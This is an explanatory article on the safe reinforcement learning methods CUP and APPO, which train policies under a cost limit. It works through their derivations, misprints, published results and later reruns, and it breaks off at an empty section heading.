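# Constrained Update Projection and Augmented PPO: Jiaming Ji's early work on safe reinforcement learning

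## Training a policy under a cost limit

Constrained Update Projection (CUP) and Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO) are algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires it to keep a second quantity, the cost of its unsafe behaviour, under a limit that a person sets. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) introduced CUP, which first improves the agent's behaviour and then corrects it for cost. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, AAAI 2023) introduced APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to an older technique, the Lagrangian method.

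Jiaming Ji contributed equally with Long Yang to CUP and with Juntao Dai to APPO, and both papers give Ji's affiliation as Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Ji's dblp bibliography page lists an earlier CUP preprint from February 2022 under a different title. Yaodong Yang of Peking University is a co-author of the NeurIPS paper but not of that preprint. By early 2024 Ji was a first-year doctoral student at Peking University's Institute for AI with Yaodong Yang as adviser, and the group had applied the idea of a cost limit to language models in a method named Safe RLHF.

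### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent acts: here, a neural network that gives the probability of each action in each state. Take a simulated robot that earns reward at every step for running forward and pays a cost at every step for its speed. Its return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. J^c(π) is the same sum taken over the costs. If J is all that matters, the robot learns to sprint. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost limit b and poses a different problem:

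maximise J(π) subject to J^c(π) ≤ b.

A policy is feasible if it meets the cost limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that linear programming can solve a CMDP exactly when there are few states and the dynamics are known. When the policy is a neural network that controls a robot's continuous movements, it can only be found by approximate search.

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes. A policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half therefore meets a limit of 25. A guarantee for each episode or each state requires a different constraint.

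In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for setting a limit on cost instead of subtracting a fixed penalty for it from the reward. A limit states the safety requirement directly, whereas nobody can work out the right penalty from that requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Somebody must still write the cost function and may write it badly, but they responded that researchers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. Safe RLHF later took this approach.

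### Judging a policy before it has run

Training proceeds in rounds. The current policy acts for thousands of steps, the algorithm uses the recorded data to update the network, and the new policy starts the next round. The difficulty is that the algorithm has to choose a new policy that respects the cost limit before that policy has produced any data.

What makes a choice possible is the advantage, A(s, a): how much better action a is in state s than the policy's average there. The cost advantage A^c(s, a) measures how much costlier it is. An identity from Kakade and Langford (2002) links advantages to whole policies. For an old policy π and a new one π′,

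J^c(π′) − J^c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A^c(s, a),

where A^c belongs to the old policy but the average runs over the states and actions of the new one. The identity is exact, and no one can compute it from the data at hand, because the new policy's states are unknown. So algorithms use a surrogate. They average over the states that the old policy visited, and weight each recorded action by the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s) to allow for the new policy's different preferences. The same device gives a surrogate for the return.

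Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) estimates the advantages from one-step prediction errors, δ_t = r_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V is a second network's forecast of the discounted reward to come. It adds these errors up as δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} and so on. With λ = 0, the estimate relies on the forecast for every reward after the first, so it is biased when the forecast is, while with λ = 1 it uses the rewards that actually followed, which vary a great deal between episodes. Practitioners choose a value in between and run the same calculation on costs, using a separate forecast of future costs.

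A surrogate is trustworthy only while the two policies stay close. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which for two distributions p and q over actions is the sum of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)); it is zero when they agree and grows as they part. Achiam and colleagues proved that if an update satisfies the cost surrogate and keeps the average KL divergence within δ, the true cost of the new policy is at most

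b + √(2δ) · γ · m / (1 − γ)²,

where m is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, that the new policy has in any state. This is a real guarantee but a weak one. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the second term comes to about 1,400 m, so even m = 0.05 allows a cost 70 above the limit.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the new policy close to the old one with less computation, using only ordinary gradient descent. Its objective for each recorded action is the smaller of ratio × A and clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A, where clip keeps the ratio between the two bounds (a margin of 0.2 is common). Once a good action is 20 per cent more likely than before, making it even more likely does not increase the objective, though clipping does not prevent the policy from changing further.

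### The Lagrangian method and its lag

The oldest way to bring the limit into such an algorithm is to put a price on cost. With a multiplier ν ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, ν) = J(π) − ν(J^c(π) − b).

Suppose an opponent picks ν to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising ν. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than make the second term zero, so L equals the return. The policy that maximises L against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy, which is the solution of the original problem.

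In practice the two sides take turns. The policy takes a gradient step up L, which for PPO means replacing the advantage A with A − νA^c. Then the multiplier takes a step down. The slope of L with respect to ν is −(J^c − b), so a step of size η gives

ν ← max(0, ν + η(J^c − b)).

This method is called PPO-Lagrangian. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation and adds that the method can oscillate. To see why, suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.02, the multiplier starts at zero, and the policy's cost falls over four rounds.

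| Round | Measured cost | Excess over 25 | ν after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 40 | +15 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 32 | +7 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 24 | −1 | 0.82 |

In the first round, the policy is at its most dangerous, but the multiplier ν is zero, so the update ignores cost. By the fourth round, the policy is within the limit and ν is almost at its peak, so the next updates keep giving up reward to push cost further below the limit than required. Shortfalls below the limit must add up to 41 before ν returns to zero. By then the policy may be far too cautious, and as ν falls, the cost climbs again. A larger step size raises ν sooner, but it also makes ν react more strongly to noise in the measured cost.

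*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Ji and Yaodong Yang co-wrote, explains this in terms of control engineering. Apart from the floor at zero, the multiplier is a running total of past violations, which makes it a pure integral controller, and such controllers lag and overshoot. The PID Lagrangian method of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), also drawn from control engineering, adds one term for the present violation and another for how fast it is changing. This reduces the oscillation, but the user now has three gains to set, and Zhang and colleagues report that good values rarely carry over from one task to another. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon proposed another correction for the lag in *CSPO*, presented at ICML 2026.

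### The methods that CUP and APPO set out to improve

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, solves a constrained problem at every update instead of gradually adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. It looks for the policy with the best return surrogate among those that satisfy the constraint on the cost surrogate and stay within a KL limit. To make this tractable, it uses linear approximations of the return and cost surrogates and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. The solution involves the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter of the network.

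In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) present PCPO, an algorithm that first improves the return within a KL limit, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the cost surrogate. This lets it recover when the current policy is already over the cost limit, where CPO's problem may have no solution. PCPO uses the same approximations as CPO and needs the same matrix inverse, which it handles with an iterative method, conjugate gradient. Yang, Ji and colleagues object that the matrix computation in both algorithms is demanding and that no theory shows how far the approximate problem is from the real one.

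By then, experiments had also produced evidence against CPO. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues trained agents on its 18 constrained environments. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 25. They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). The figures below are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 in each row.

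| Measure | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 0.784 | 0.24 | 0.331 |
| Final cost above the limit | 0.593 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate over all of training | 0.646 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit and CPO did not, which contradicted the 2017 results of Achiam, an author of both papers. Later authors, Dai and Ji among them, cite this as evidence that simple Lagrangian methods match or beat the quadratic ones. That reading depends on Ray and colleagues' stated rule that any agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that keeps it. CPO earned more than twice the return of either rival but exceeded the limit. An agent can also keep the limit without doing its task. On the six environments with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept the robot safe but had a normalised return of 0.0. The benchmark used three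 random seeds per environment and hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warned against taking the scores as the best each algorithm could do.

The finding encouraged work on first-order methods, which need only ordinary gradients. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) presents one such method, FOCOPS. It first works out the best feasible update as if the policy could take any form, which gives a nearly explicit formula. It then fits the network to that ideal policy with gradient steps on sampled data, without inverting a matrix. FOCOPS still relies on a multiplier, so Dai and colleagues class it with the Lagrangian methods.

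Penalty methods drop the adaptive multiplier and build the limit into the objective. IPO, from Liu, Ding and Liu (2020), adds a logarithmic barrier that falls towards minus infinity as cost approaches the limit from below. IPO therefore has to start from a feasible policy and stay feasible, which Dai and colleagues say cannot be relied on in practice. P3O, which another group published in 2022, adds a penalty equal to a fixed factor times any cost above the limit. The factor must exceed the multiplier at the optimum, or the policy can improve its objective by breaking the limit. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, and a factor set high to be safe also magnifies errors in the estimated cost.

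### What to check in a safe reinforcement learning result

Most papers report final return first, but it means little without the final cost, since an agent can nearly always increase its return by exceeding the cost limit. A final cost above the limit is a failure, and one far below it suggests that the method gave up reward unnecessarily. The spread across random seeds also matters, because several runs can be well over the limit even when the mean is just under it.

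Neither figure describes what happened during training, which is when an agent that learns in the real world does damage. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of steps, but concede that a run that swings between costs of 5 and 45 has the same rate as one that stays at 25. Belouadah and colleagues add three measures that distinguish such runs: how often the policy breaks the limit, how long it takes to return to safety, and how much reward it keeps while doing so.

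The last thing to look for is tuning effort, which papers seldom report in full. A multiplier has a step size and a starting value to tune, a PID controller has three gains, and a penalty method has a penalty factor. It matters whether the experimenters used one setting for every task or tuned for each separately, and whether they tuned the baselines as thoroughly as the new method.

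## Constrained Update Projection: improve the policy, then correct it for cost

CUP follows the same two steps as PCPO but uses only ordinary gradients, so it doesn't need to invert a matrix. Yang and colleagues also wanted to extend the theory to GAE. Algorithms such as FOCOPS already used GAE to estimate advantages, but the bounds that justified their surrogates covered only plain advantages.

### A bound that allows for GAE

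A surrogate uses the old policy's states in place of the new policy's, so a safety guarantee has to limit the resulting error. For any function that assigns a forecast to each state, Yang and colleagues write a policy's return as the average forecast at the start of an episode plus a weighted sum of later prediction errors. Subtracting the old policy's return from the new policy's leaves a difference in prediction errors, still averaged over the new policy's states. They then switch to the old policy's states and bound the error this introduces by the distance between the two state distributions times the largest expected prediction error. Finally, they bound the distance between the state distributions by the distance between the policies.

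If the forecast is the old policy's expected future cost, the result for an old policy π and a new policy π′ is

J^c(π′) − J^c(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ̃) × the average of [A^c(s, a) + 2ι · ε · TV(s)].

A^c is now the GAE cost advantage, and the average runs over the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. TV(s), the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. The term ε is the largest expected size, in any state, of a one-step error in the cost forecast. A matching lower bound holds for the return. The two constants are

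γ̃ = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) and ι = γ(1 − λ)(1 + γλ(n − 1)) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γλ)),

where n is the number of states. At λ = 0 they reduce to γ and γ/(1 − γ), and the bound is the same as the one that Achiam and colleagues proved for CPO.

In the February 2022 draft of *CUP*, Yang, Ji and colleagues gave an error term that, at λ = 0, was smaller than CPO's by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. They offered this as part of the reason CUP performed so well. The published version has a different constant, and its error term only matches CPO's. For λ above 0, the draft's error term eventually shrinks as the number of states grows, while the published one keeps growing.

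### The two steps and their guarantee

Let π_k be the policy at the start of round k. The first step ignores cost and looks for the policy that maximises

the average of ratio × A − α_k √KL(π_k, π),

where A is the GAE advantage, KL is averaged over states, and α_k sets the price of moving away from π_k. The result is a temporary policy, π_{k+½}, which may break the cost limit. The second step finds the policy closest to π_{k+½} that satisfies

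J^c(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ̃) × the average of A^c + β_k √KL(π_k, π) ≤ b.

The first two terms are the cost surrogate. The third is a safety margin that widens as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. If β_k is large enough to cover the error term in the bound above, any policy that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the actual cost constraint.

Theorem 2 of the paper limits what can go wrong in one round. If χ_k is the average KL divergence between π_k and the temporary policy, the cost of the new policy is at most

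b + ι β_k √(2χ_k) ε / (1 − γ̃),

and the return can fall by no more than a similar amount, with α_k in place of β_k.

The problem is that ι can be very large. At γ = 0.99, it is 99 when λ = 0. When λ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments, it is about 78,000 with 1,000 states, because the proof sums the difference between the policies over every state instead of averaging it over the states visited. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states and ι has no finite value. Yang and colleagues tested CUP only on tasks of this kind, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any of them.

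A large ι also makes the safety margin impractical. If ε and the average KL divergence are both 0.01, the margin would have to be about 14 at λ = 0, and about 660 at λ = 0.95 with 1,000 states, to cover the error term. The cost limits in the main experiments lie between 20 and 103, so an algorithm that applied the full margin could hardly change its policy.

The proof assumes that π_k is feasible, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. It also multiplies the error term by β_k, although the cost bound it relies on contains no such factor. The extra factor matters because Yang and colleagues conclude that CUP becomes safe as α_k and β_k approach zero. But β_k is the weight on the safety margin, so letting it approach zero removes the margin without reducing the surrogate's error. Taking smaller steps would reduce the worst-case violation.

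There is another slip in the argument for solving the second step with a multiplier. The method replaces the constraint with a price ν and looks for the policy that minimises

distance to π_{k+½} + ν × (left-hand side of the constraint − b),

with ν set as an opponent would set it. For this to be equivalent to the constrained problem, the usual condition is that some policy lies strictly below the limit. Yang and colleagues argue that π_k always does, since the left-hand side is 0 there. By their own definition it is J^c(π_k): the average advantage and the KL term vanish at π_k, but its cost does not. The argument therefore works only when the current policy is already under the limit, and not when it most needs correcting.

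### The algorithm as run

The algorithm that they present for practical use is simpler than the theory. Each round has five stages:

1. Run π_k for a batch of episodes, 5,000 steps in the experiments. Measure its cost and compute the reward and cost advantages with GAE.
2. Take gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, using reward advantages only. This gives π_{k+½}.
3. Update the multiplier: ν ← max(0, ν + η(J^c(π_k) − b)). The experiments used η = 0.01 and capped ν at 2.
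4. Take gradient steps to minimise the average of KL(π_{k+½}, π) + ν × (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ) × ratio × A^c, where the ratio compares π with π_k.
5. Refit the two networks that forecast reward and cost.

Clipping replaces the theory's KL penalty in the first step, which removes α_k. The second step omits the β_k term and the safety margin it provided. The multiplier follows the same rule as in PPO-Lagrangian. The projection is reduced to a separate training pass, in which a penalty pushes the policy toward lower cost and the KL term keeps it near π_{k+½}.

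The multiplier rule is itself an approximation. The correct slope for ν is the cost surrogate of the policy under correction, minus the limit. Yang and colleagues drop the surrogate's advantage term, arguing that the average cost advantage is roughly zero because the new policy stays close to the old one. But that average estimates how much cost the improvement step has just added.

The CUP paper also contains two misprints that matter for implementation. The function g that defines the clipping has 1 + ε in both branches (this ε is PPO's clipping margin, not the forecast error above), but the branch for negative advantages needs 1 − ε. As printed, an action that turned out worse than average has no effect on the gradient until its probability has risen by more than the margin, so the policy does not learn to avoid it. The pseudocode then subtracts g from the objective instead of taking the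 smaller of the two. Since g does not depend on the new policy, subtracting it does not affect the gradient, and no clipping occurs. Implementations should use the standard PPO formula, which the paper also gives.

The paper leaves unclear whether the reported runs used clipping. Its table of settings lists no clipping coefficient for CUP. The CUP column is identical to the FOCOPS column and includes a temperature of 1.5 and a trust-region bound of 0.02, which are FOCOPS settings. However, the paper also reports stable results from an experiment that varies the clipping margin. A reader who wants to reproduce the scores has to rely on the released code.

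### One update by hand

A one-step problem with a single state shows what the shortcut for ν does. The agent chooses between a risky action, which has a cost of 1, and a safe one, which has a cost of 0, so the expected cost is the probability of the risky action. The cost limit is 0.6, and the current probability is 0.5. The risky action earns more reward, so the improvement step raises its probability to 0.7.

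An exact projection would move to the nearest feasible policy and bring the probability down to 0.6. The practical version looks for the probability q that minimises

0.7 log(0.7/q) + 0.3 log(0.3/(1 − q)) + ν(q − 0.5).

The first two terms are the KL divergence from the temporary policy, and q − 0.5 is the average cost advantage. Setting the derivative to zero gives ν = 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q). The corrected probability is therefore 0.6 only if ν is 0.417. With ν = 0 the probability stays at 0.7, and with ν = 1 it falls to 0.452, much lower than the limit requires.

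CUP sets ν from the cost of the policy that collected the data, which was 0.5. This is under the limit of 0.6, so if ν starts at zero, it stays there and the correction step does nothing. The agent enters the next round with a cost of 0.7, and the algorithm begins to raise ν only after measuring that violation. With η = 0.01, an excess of 0.1 raises ν by 0.001, far less than the 0.417 required. Costs in the robot tasks are much larger, so ν moves faster there, but the delay is the same. The full slope, evaluated at the temporary policy, is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.1, so using it would have revealed the violation before the policy ran.

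In practice, CUP is thus a Lagrangian method with its update split in two, and it has the same lag as PPO-Lagrangian. Yang and colleagues' plots of the multiplier ν are consistent with this. The multiplier stays inactive while the measured cost is under the limit, most visibly on the Ant, Humanoid and Hopper tasks, so the correction step does not adjust for cost during those periods.

### The published results

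The main experiments used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten random seeds per task. In four tasks, a robot receives reward for moving and incurs cost for its speed. In Humanoid-Circle, it receives reward for running around a circle and incurs cost for leaving a strip in the middle. The table gives mean return, then mean cost, for CUP and two of the five methods it was compared with.

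| Task | Cost limit | CUP | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1743.66 / 99.11 | 1662.53 / 101.31 | 1012.02 / 112.45 |
| Hopper | 83 | 2025.56 / 79.98 | 1687.72 / 102.3 | 1010.2 / 83.28 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 33.38 / 23.31 | 28.15 / 26.54 | 35.58 / 54.91 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 1066.83 / 19.91 | 542.5 / 20.04 | 322.11 / 22.94 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 768.65 / 48.23 | 713.04 / 47.73 | 243.35 / 41.17 |

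CUP was the only algorithm to meet all five limits, and it had the highest return on every task except Swimmer, where PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return at over twice the permitted cost. CUP's costs were just under the limits, so it gave up little reward unnecessarily. These results are strong, but the comparison with PPO-Lagrangian was not quite even, because the experimenters capped that algorithm's multiplier at 1 and CUP's at 2. A multiplier at its cap cannot rise further, however large the violation, which may account for some of PPO-Lagrangian's excess cost.

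The results on Safety Gym are weaker. Yang and colleagues used four of its tasks, with a cost limit of 25. They plotted learning curves from three seeds, although the caption of their results table says ten.

| Task | CUP return | CUP cost | Best return among rivals within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.74 | 24.74 | 16.17 (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| PointButton | 19.52 | 26.67 | 8.36 (FOCOPS) |
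| CarGoal | 27.41 | 30.81 | 17.78 (TRPO-Lagrangian) |
| CarButton | 12.12 | 29.41 | 9.47 (FOCOPS) |

CUP exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, and on each of those at least one other algorithm stayed within it. Under Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, which puts safe agents first, CUP ranks first only on PointGoal. But Yang and colleagues write that it significantly outperforms every baseline on all the tasks except CarGoal. They also report that CUP achieves a return of 21.27 within the safe region on PointButton, which does not match their own table.

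They also varied several settings, including the cost limit on Swimmer, which they set at five values from 10 to 30, and report that cost stayed near the target throughout. The paper does not discuss CUP's weaknesses. On the checklist that NeurIPS requires, they answered "No" when asked whether they had described the limitations of their work.

### What later reruns found

The first large rerun came from Ji's own group. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested CUP and seven other safe algorithms on 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks, in which a robot must run without going too fast. The group reimplemented the algorithms and expressed each return as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's return.

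CUP stayed within the cost limit on all six velocity tasks, which supports the original claim that it controls cost there, but its advantage in return largely disappeared. In the 2022 paper, CUP's return on Humanoid was more than three times PPO-Lagrangian's, but in the rerun CUP scored 0.68 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.72. On Ant the scores were 0.55 and 0.54. Hopper was the only velocity task on which CUP kept a clear lead (0.73 to 0.58). The tasks are not identical to the earlier ones, but a change this large suggests that much of the original gap came from how the PPO-Lagrangian baseline was set up.

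CUP exceeded the cost limit on nine of the 20 navigation tasks, compared with six for PPO-Lagrangian and 13 for FOCOPS. Its cost was 5.5 times the limit on CarButton and 5.2 times the limit on the same task with a racing car, and it earned almost no reward on either. Layouts in the navigation tasks change at random, and Ji and colleagues found that the performance of all the algorithms fluctuated more there than on the velocity tasks. The researchers who reran CUP had no obvious motive to make it look bad, since Ji and Dai worked on both studies.

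In the CSPO study, Belouadah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, who were outside Ji's group, tested CUP using the group's OmniSafe software library, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. On Ant, CUP earned a reward of 2,840 at a cost of 26.6, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,134 at 24.3. On PointButton, CUP earned 3.56 at a cost of 30.1, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 9.05 at 24.1. PPO-Lagrangian, the simpler method, earned more on both tasks and stayed within the limit. The researchers were promoting a competing algorithm, so they had less reason to tune CUP well, but the same was true of PPO-Lagrangian, which was also one of their baselines.

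Belouadah and colleagues argue that the projections in CUP and FOCOPS restore feasibility without preserving the solution of the original problem. The feasible policy closest to π_{k+½} need not be the one with the highest return, and a sequence of such corrections can settle in the wrong place. Their own algorithm, CSPO, has no projection. It keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a second price on cost, which applies only while the cost surrogate is above the limit:

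effective price = ν + c × (surrogate − b) / (size of the surrogate's gradient)².

The constant c lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the squared gradient makes the correction smaller when the cost is more sensitive to changes in the network.

Because CSPO recomputes the surrogate during the update, it can react before the new policy has run. In the one-state example, the extra penalty would take effect as soon as the risky action's probability passed 0.6. CSPO's average cost was under 25 on all nine tasks in the study. On HalfCheetah, however, FOCOPS also kept within the limit and had a higher reward, 2,871 to CSPO's 2,008. Belouadah and colleagues chose different values of c for the two kinds of task, 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, though they propose a rule that sets c automatically from the size of the violation.

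## Augmented PPO: adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian

APPO keeps the single policy update of PPO-Lagrangian but changes how heavily cost is penalised. PPO-Lagrangian weights every unit of cost by the same multiplier ν throughout an update. Dai and colleagues add a quadratic term, so the weight rises with the size of a violation and falls when the policy is well under the limit. The result is an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool of constrained optimisation since around 1970.

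### Deriving the objective

Let φ be a policy's cost minus the limit, J^c(π) − b, so that the constraint is φ ≤ 0. A quadratic penalty suits an equation better than an inequality because it penalizes deviations in both directions. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce a slack variable p ≥ 0, the unused part of the limit, and rewrite the constraint as φ + p = 0. A policy with a cost of 22 under a limit of 25 has φ = −3 and satisfies the equation with p = 3.

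The task is now to find the policy and the slack that minimise

−R(π) + ν(φ + p) + (σ/2)(φ + p)²,

where R(π) is the average reward advantage, which stands in for the return, and σ is the penalty factor. For any given policy, this expression is a parabola in p with its lowest point at p = −φ − ν/σ. If that value is negative, the best permitted slack is zero. Either way, φ + p equals the larger of φ and −ν/σ. Substituting this and completing the square removes p altogether:

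−R(π) + (σ/2) × [max(0, φ + ν/σ)² − (ν/σ)²].

The gradient of this objective is −∇R + max(0, ν + σφ)∇φ, so the weight on cost is max(0, ν + σφ) instead of the plain Lagrangian's ν. With ν = 1, σ = 0.5 and a limit of 25, the two weights compare as follows.

| Policy's cost | φ | Weight in the plain Lagrangian | Weight in APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | +5 | 1 | 3.5 |

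The weight becomes positive at a cost of 23, which is ν/σ below the limit, so APPO starts to penalize the cost before a violation occurs.

After the policy update, the multiplier changes by the same formula:

ν ← max(0, ν + σφ).

At the best feasible policy, the reward gradient equals the cost gradient weighted by the ideal multiplier ν*. At the end of an APPO update, it equals the cost gradient weighted by ν + σφ, so ν + σφ is the natural estimate of ν*. Solving for the violation φ gives the paper's Proposition 1, that near the optimum, and with the constraint active, the violation is about (ν* − ν)/σ. It shrinks as ν approaches ν* or as σ grows.

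The one-state problem used above for CUP shows how the quadratic penalty helps. The cost is the probability q of the risky action, the limit is 0.6, and the risky action earns 1 more than the safe one. The plain Lagrangian is linear in q, so its best policy is q = 1 if ν is below 1 and q = 0 if ν is above 1. At ν = 1 every policy scores the same, so it never singles out q = 0.6. With σ = 5 and ν = 0, APPO raises q only to 0.8, where 5(q − 0.6) = 1. The multiplier then becomes 1, and the next update brings q to 0.6.

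### What the theorem covers

Dai and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for every σ above some finite threshold, the augmented problem has the same feasible optimal policies as the original constrained problem. A quadratic penalty without a multiplier lacks this property. In the example, keeping ν at zero leaves the agent at 0.6 + 1/σ, which is over the limit for any finite σ.

The theorem concerns exact solutions, so it does not cover a neural network that takes a few gradient steps and stops short of the minimum. It also assumes that the true cost of each candidate policy is known, whereas the algorithm estimates cost from clipped surrogates and a finite sample. The theorem does not give the threshold for σ or show that alternating between updates to the policy and the multiplier reaches the solution.

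### The algorithm and its misprints

In each round, the algorithm takes gradient steps on a clipped version of the objective. The reward term is the same as in PPO. The cost term uses the larger of ratio × A^c and clip(ratio) × A^c, so making a costly action less likely stops lowering this term once the ratio falls below the clipping range. The algorithm then updates ν and, if necessary, raises σ.

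The practical objective, equation 16, has a sign error that would carry over to any implementation that copies it as printed. It subtracts the current violation J^c(π_k) − b inside the square, where the derivation in equation 9 adds it. With ν = 1, σ = 0.5 and a cost limit of 25, an unsafe policy with a cost of 30 should start the update with a weight of 3.5 on cost, but the printed formula gives 0, so the algorithm would ignore the violation. For a safe policy with a cost of 22, the weight should be 0, but the formula gives 2.5 and would penalize cost unnecessarily.

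Equation 16 also omits the factor 1/(1 − γ), which converts average advantages into changes in total cost. At γ = 0.99, the omission makes the penalty 100 times less responsive to the cost the update adds. Restoring the factor multiplies the cost gradient by 100, so ν and σ need smaller values.

The pseudocode updates ν and σ inside the loop over mini-batches. An implementation that followed it literally would add the same measured violation to ν ten times if there were ten mini-batches.

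The update rule multiplies σ by a constant above 1 whenever the deviation, the absolute value of max(J^c(π_k) − b, −ν/σ), exceeds 1/σ. The rule never lowers σ, and the threshold falls as σ grows, from 2 at σ = 0.5 to 0.2 at σ = 5. Measured costs can easily vary by more than 0.2 between batches, so noise alone can keep σ rising. Even a safe policy can trigger an increase. With ν = 2, σ = 0.5 and a cost of 20, which is 5 below the limit, the deviation is 4, twice the threshold.

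### The published results

Dai and colleagues tested APPO on eight tasks from three benchmark suites. In the Run tasks, a robot must stay under half the speed an unconstrained PPO agent reaches. In the Circle tasks, it must move fast near a circle's edge without leaving a safety zone. The Goal and Button tasks come from Safety Gym. The baselines included a plain Lagrangian method (PDO), the PID Lagrangian method (CPPO-PID), FOCOPS, IPO, P3O, CPO and PCPO. The table gives means with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

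| Task | Cost limit | APPO return | APPO cost | Best rival return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 103.12 | 1062.9 ± 4.4 | 102.2 ± 6.6 | 1058.2 ± 7.2 (FOCOPS) |
| Humanoid Run | 20.14 | 4989.2 ± 2.3 | 18.8 ± 2.7 | 4989.8 ± 2.1 (CPPO-PID) |
| Ball Circle | 3 | 768.1 ± 32.0 | 2.3 ± 7.5 | 761.1 ± 23.9 (CPPO-PID) |
| Car Circle | 3 | 1262.9 ± 52.6 | 2.1 ± 2.3 | 1239.5 ± 45.2 (PDO) |
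| Point Goal | 25 | 23.6 ± 4.1 | 24.3 ± 19.7 | 22.8 ± 1.3 (FOCOPS) |
| Car Goal | 25 | 28.1 ± 4.3 | 18.5 ± 25.0 | 28.1 ± 6.9 (PDO) |
| Point Button | 25 | 8.6 ± 7.3 | 20.4 ± 25.1 | 7.0 ± 4.3 (P3O) |
| Car Button | 25 | 2.2 ± 2.4 | 23.9 ± 52.3 | 1.8 ± 2.6 (PDO) |

Among methods that stayed within the limit, APPO had the highest return on six tasks, tied on Car Goal and finished slightly behind on Humanoid. No rival did as well across all the tasks. But APPO's interval overlaps the best rival's on every task, so the table does not establish a lead on any single task. Dai and colleagues highlight an average gain of 41 per cent on Car Button, where all the safe methods had returns close to zero.

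They also claim "precise cost control". The Run results support this, with mean costs just under the limit and narrow intervals, but the Safety Gym results do not. An interval of 23.9 ± 52.3 on Car Button is compatible with a mean cost three times the limit, and on Point Goal the cost of FOCOPS was far less uncertain (24.8 ± 3.5). PDO, FOCOPS, CPPO-PID and P3O also kept their mean costs under all eight limits.

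The training curves are better evidence for APPO. On Ant Run, Dai and colleagues plotted cost and multiplier together. PDO's multiplier lagged behind its cost, and the cost swung above and below the limit. CPPO-PID had a shorter lag, and FOCOPS, which caps its multiplier, stopped oscillating after about 200 of the 500 epochs. APPO's cost settled closest to the limit. It also settled near each of three different limits (60, 103.12 and 140), while PDO's cost oscillated at all of them. However, Dai and colleagues call Ant Run a toy task, and most of the algorithms eventually solved it.

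Another test used Point Goal with cost limits of 25 and 50. Every method was tuned only at 50. APPO adapted to the stricter limit without retuning, while IPO and P3O appeared to need it. In the same test, APPO controlled cost less well without its multiplier, as expected from the theory, since a quadratic penalty alone has zero gradient at the limit.

### Comparing APPO with CUP

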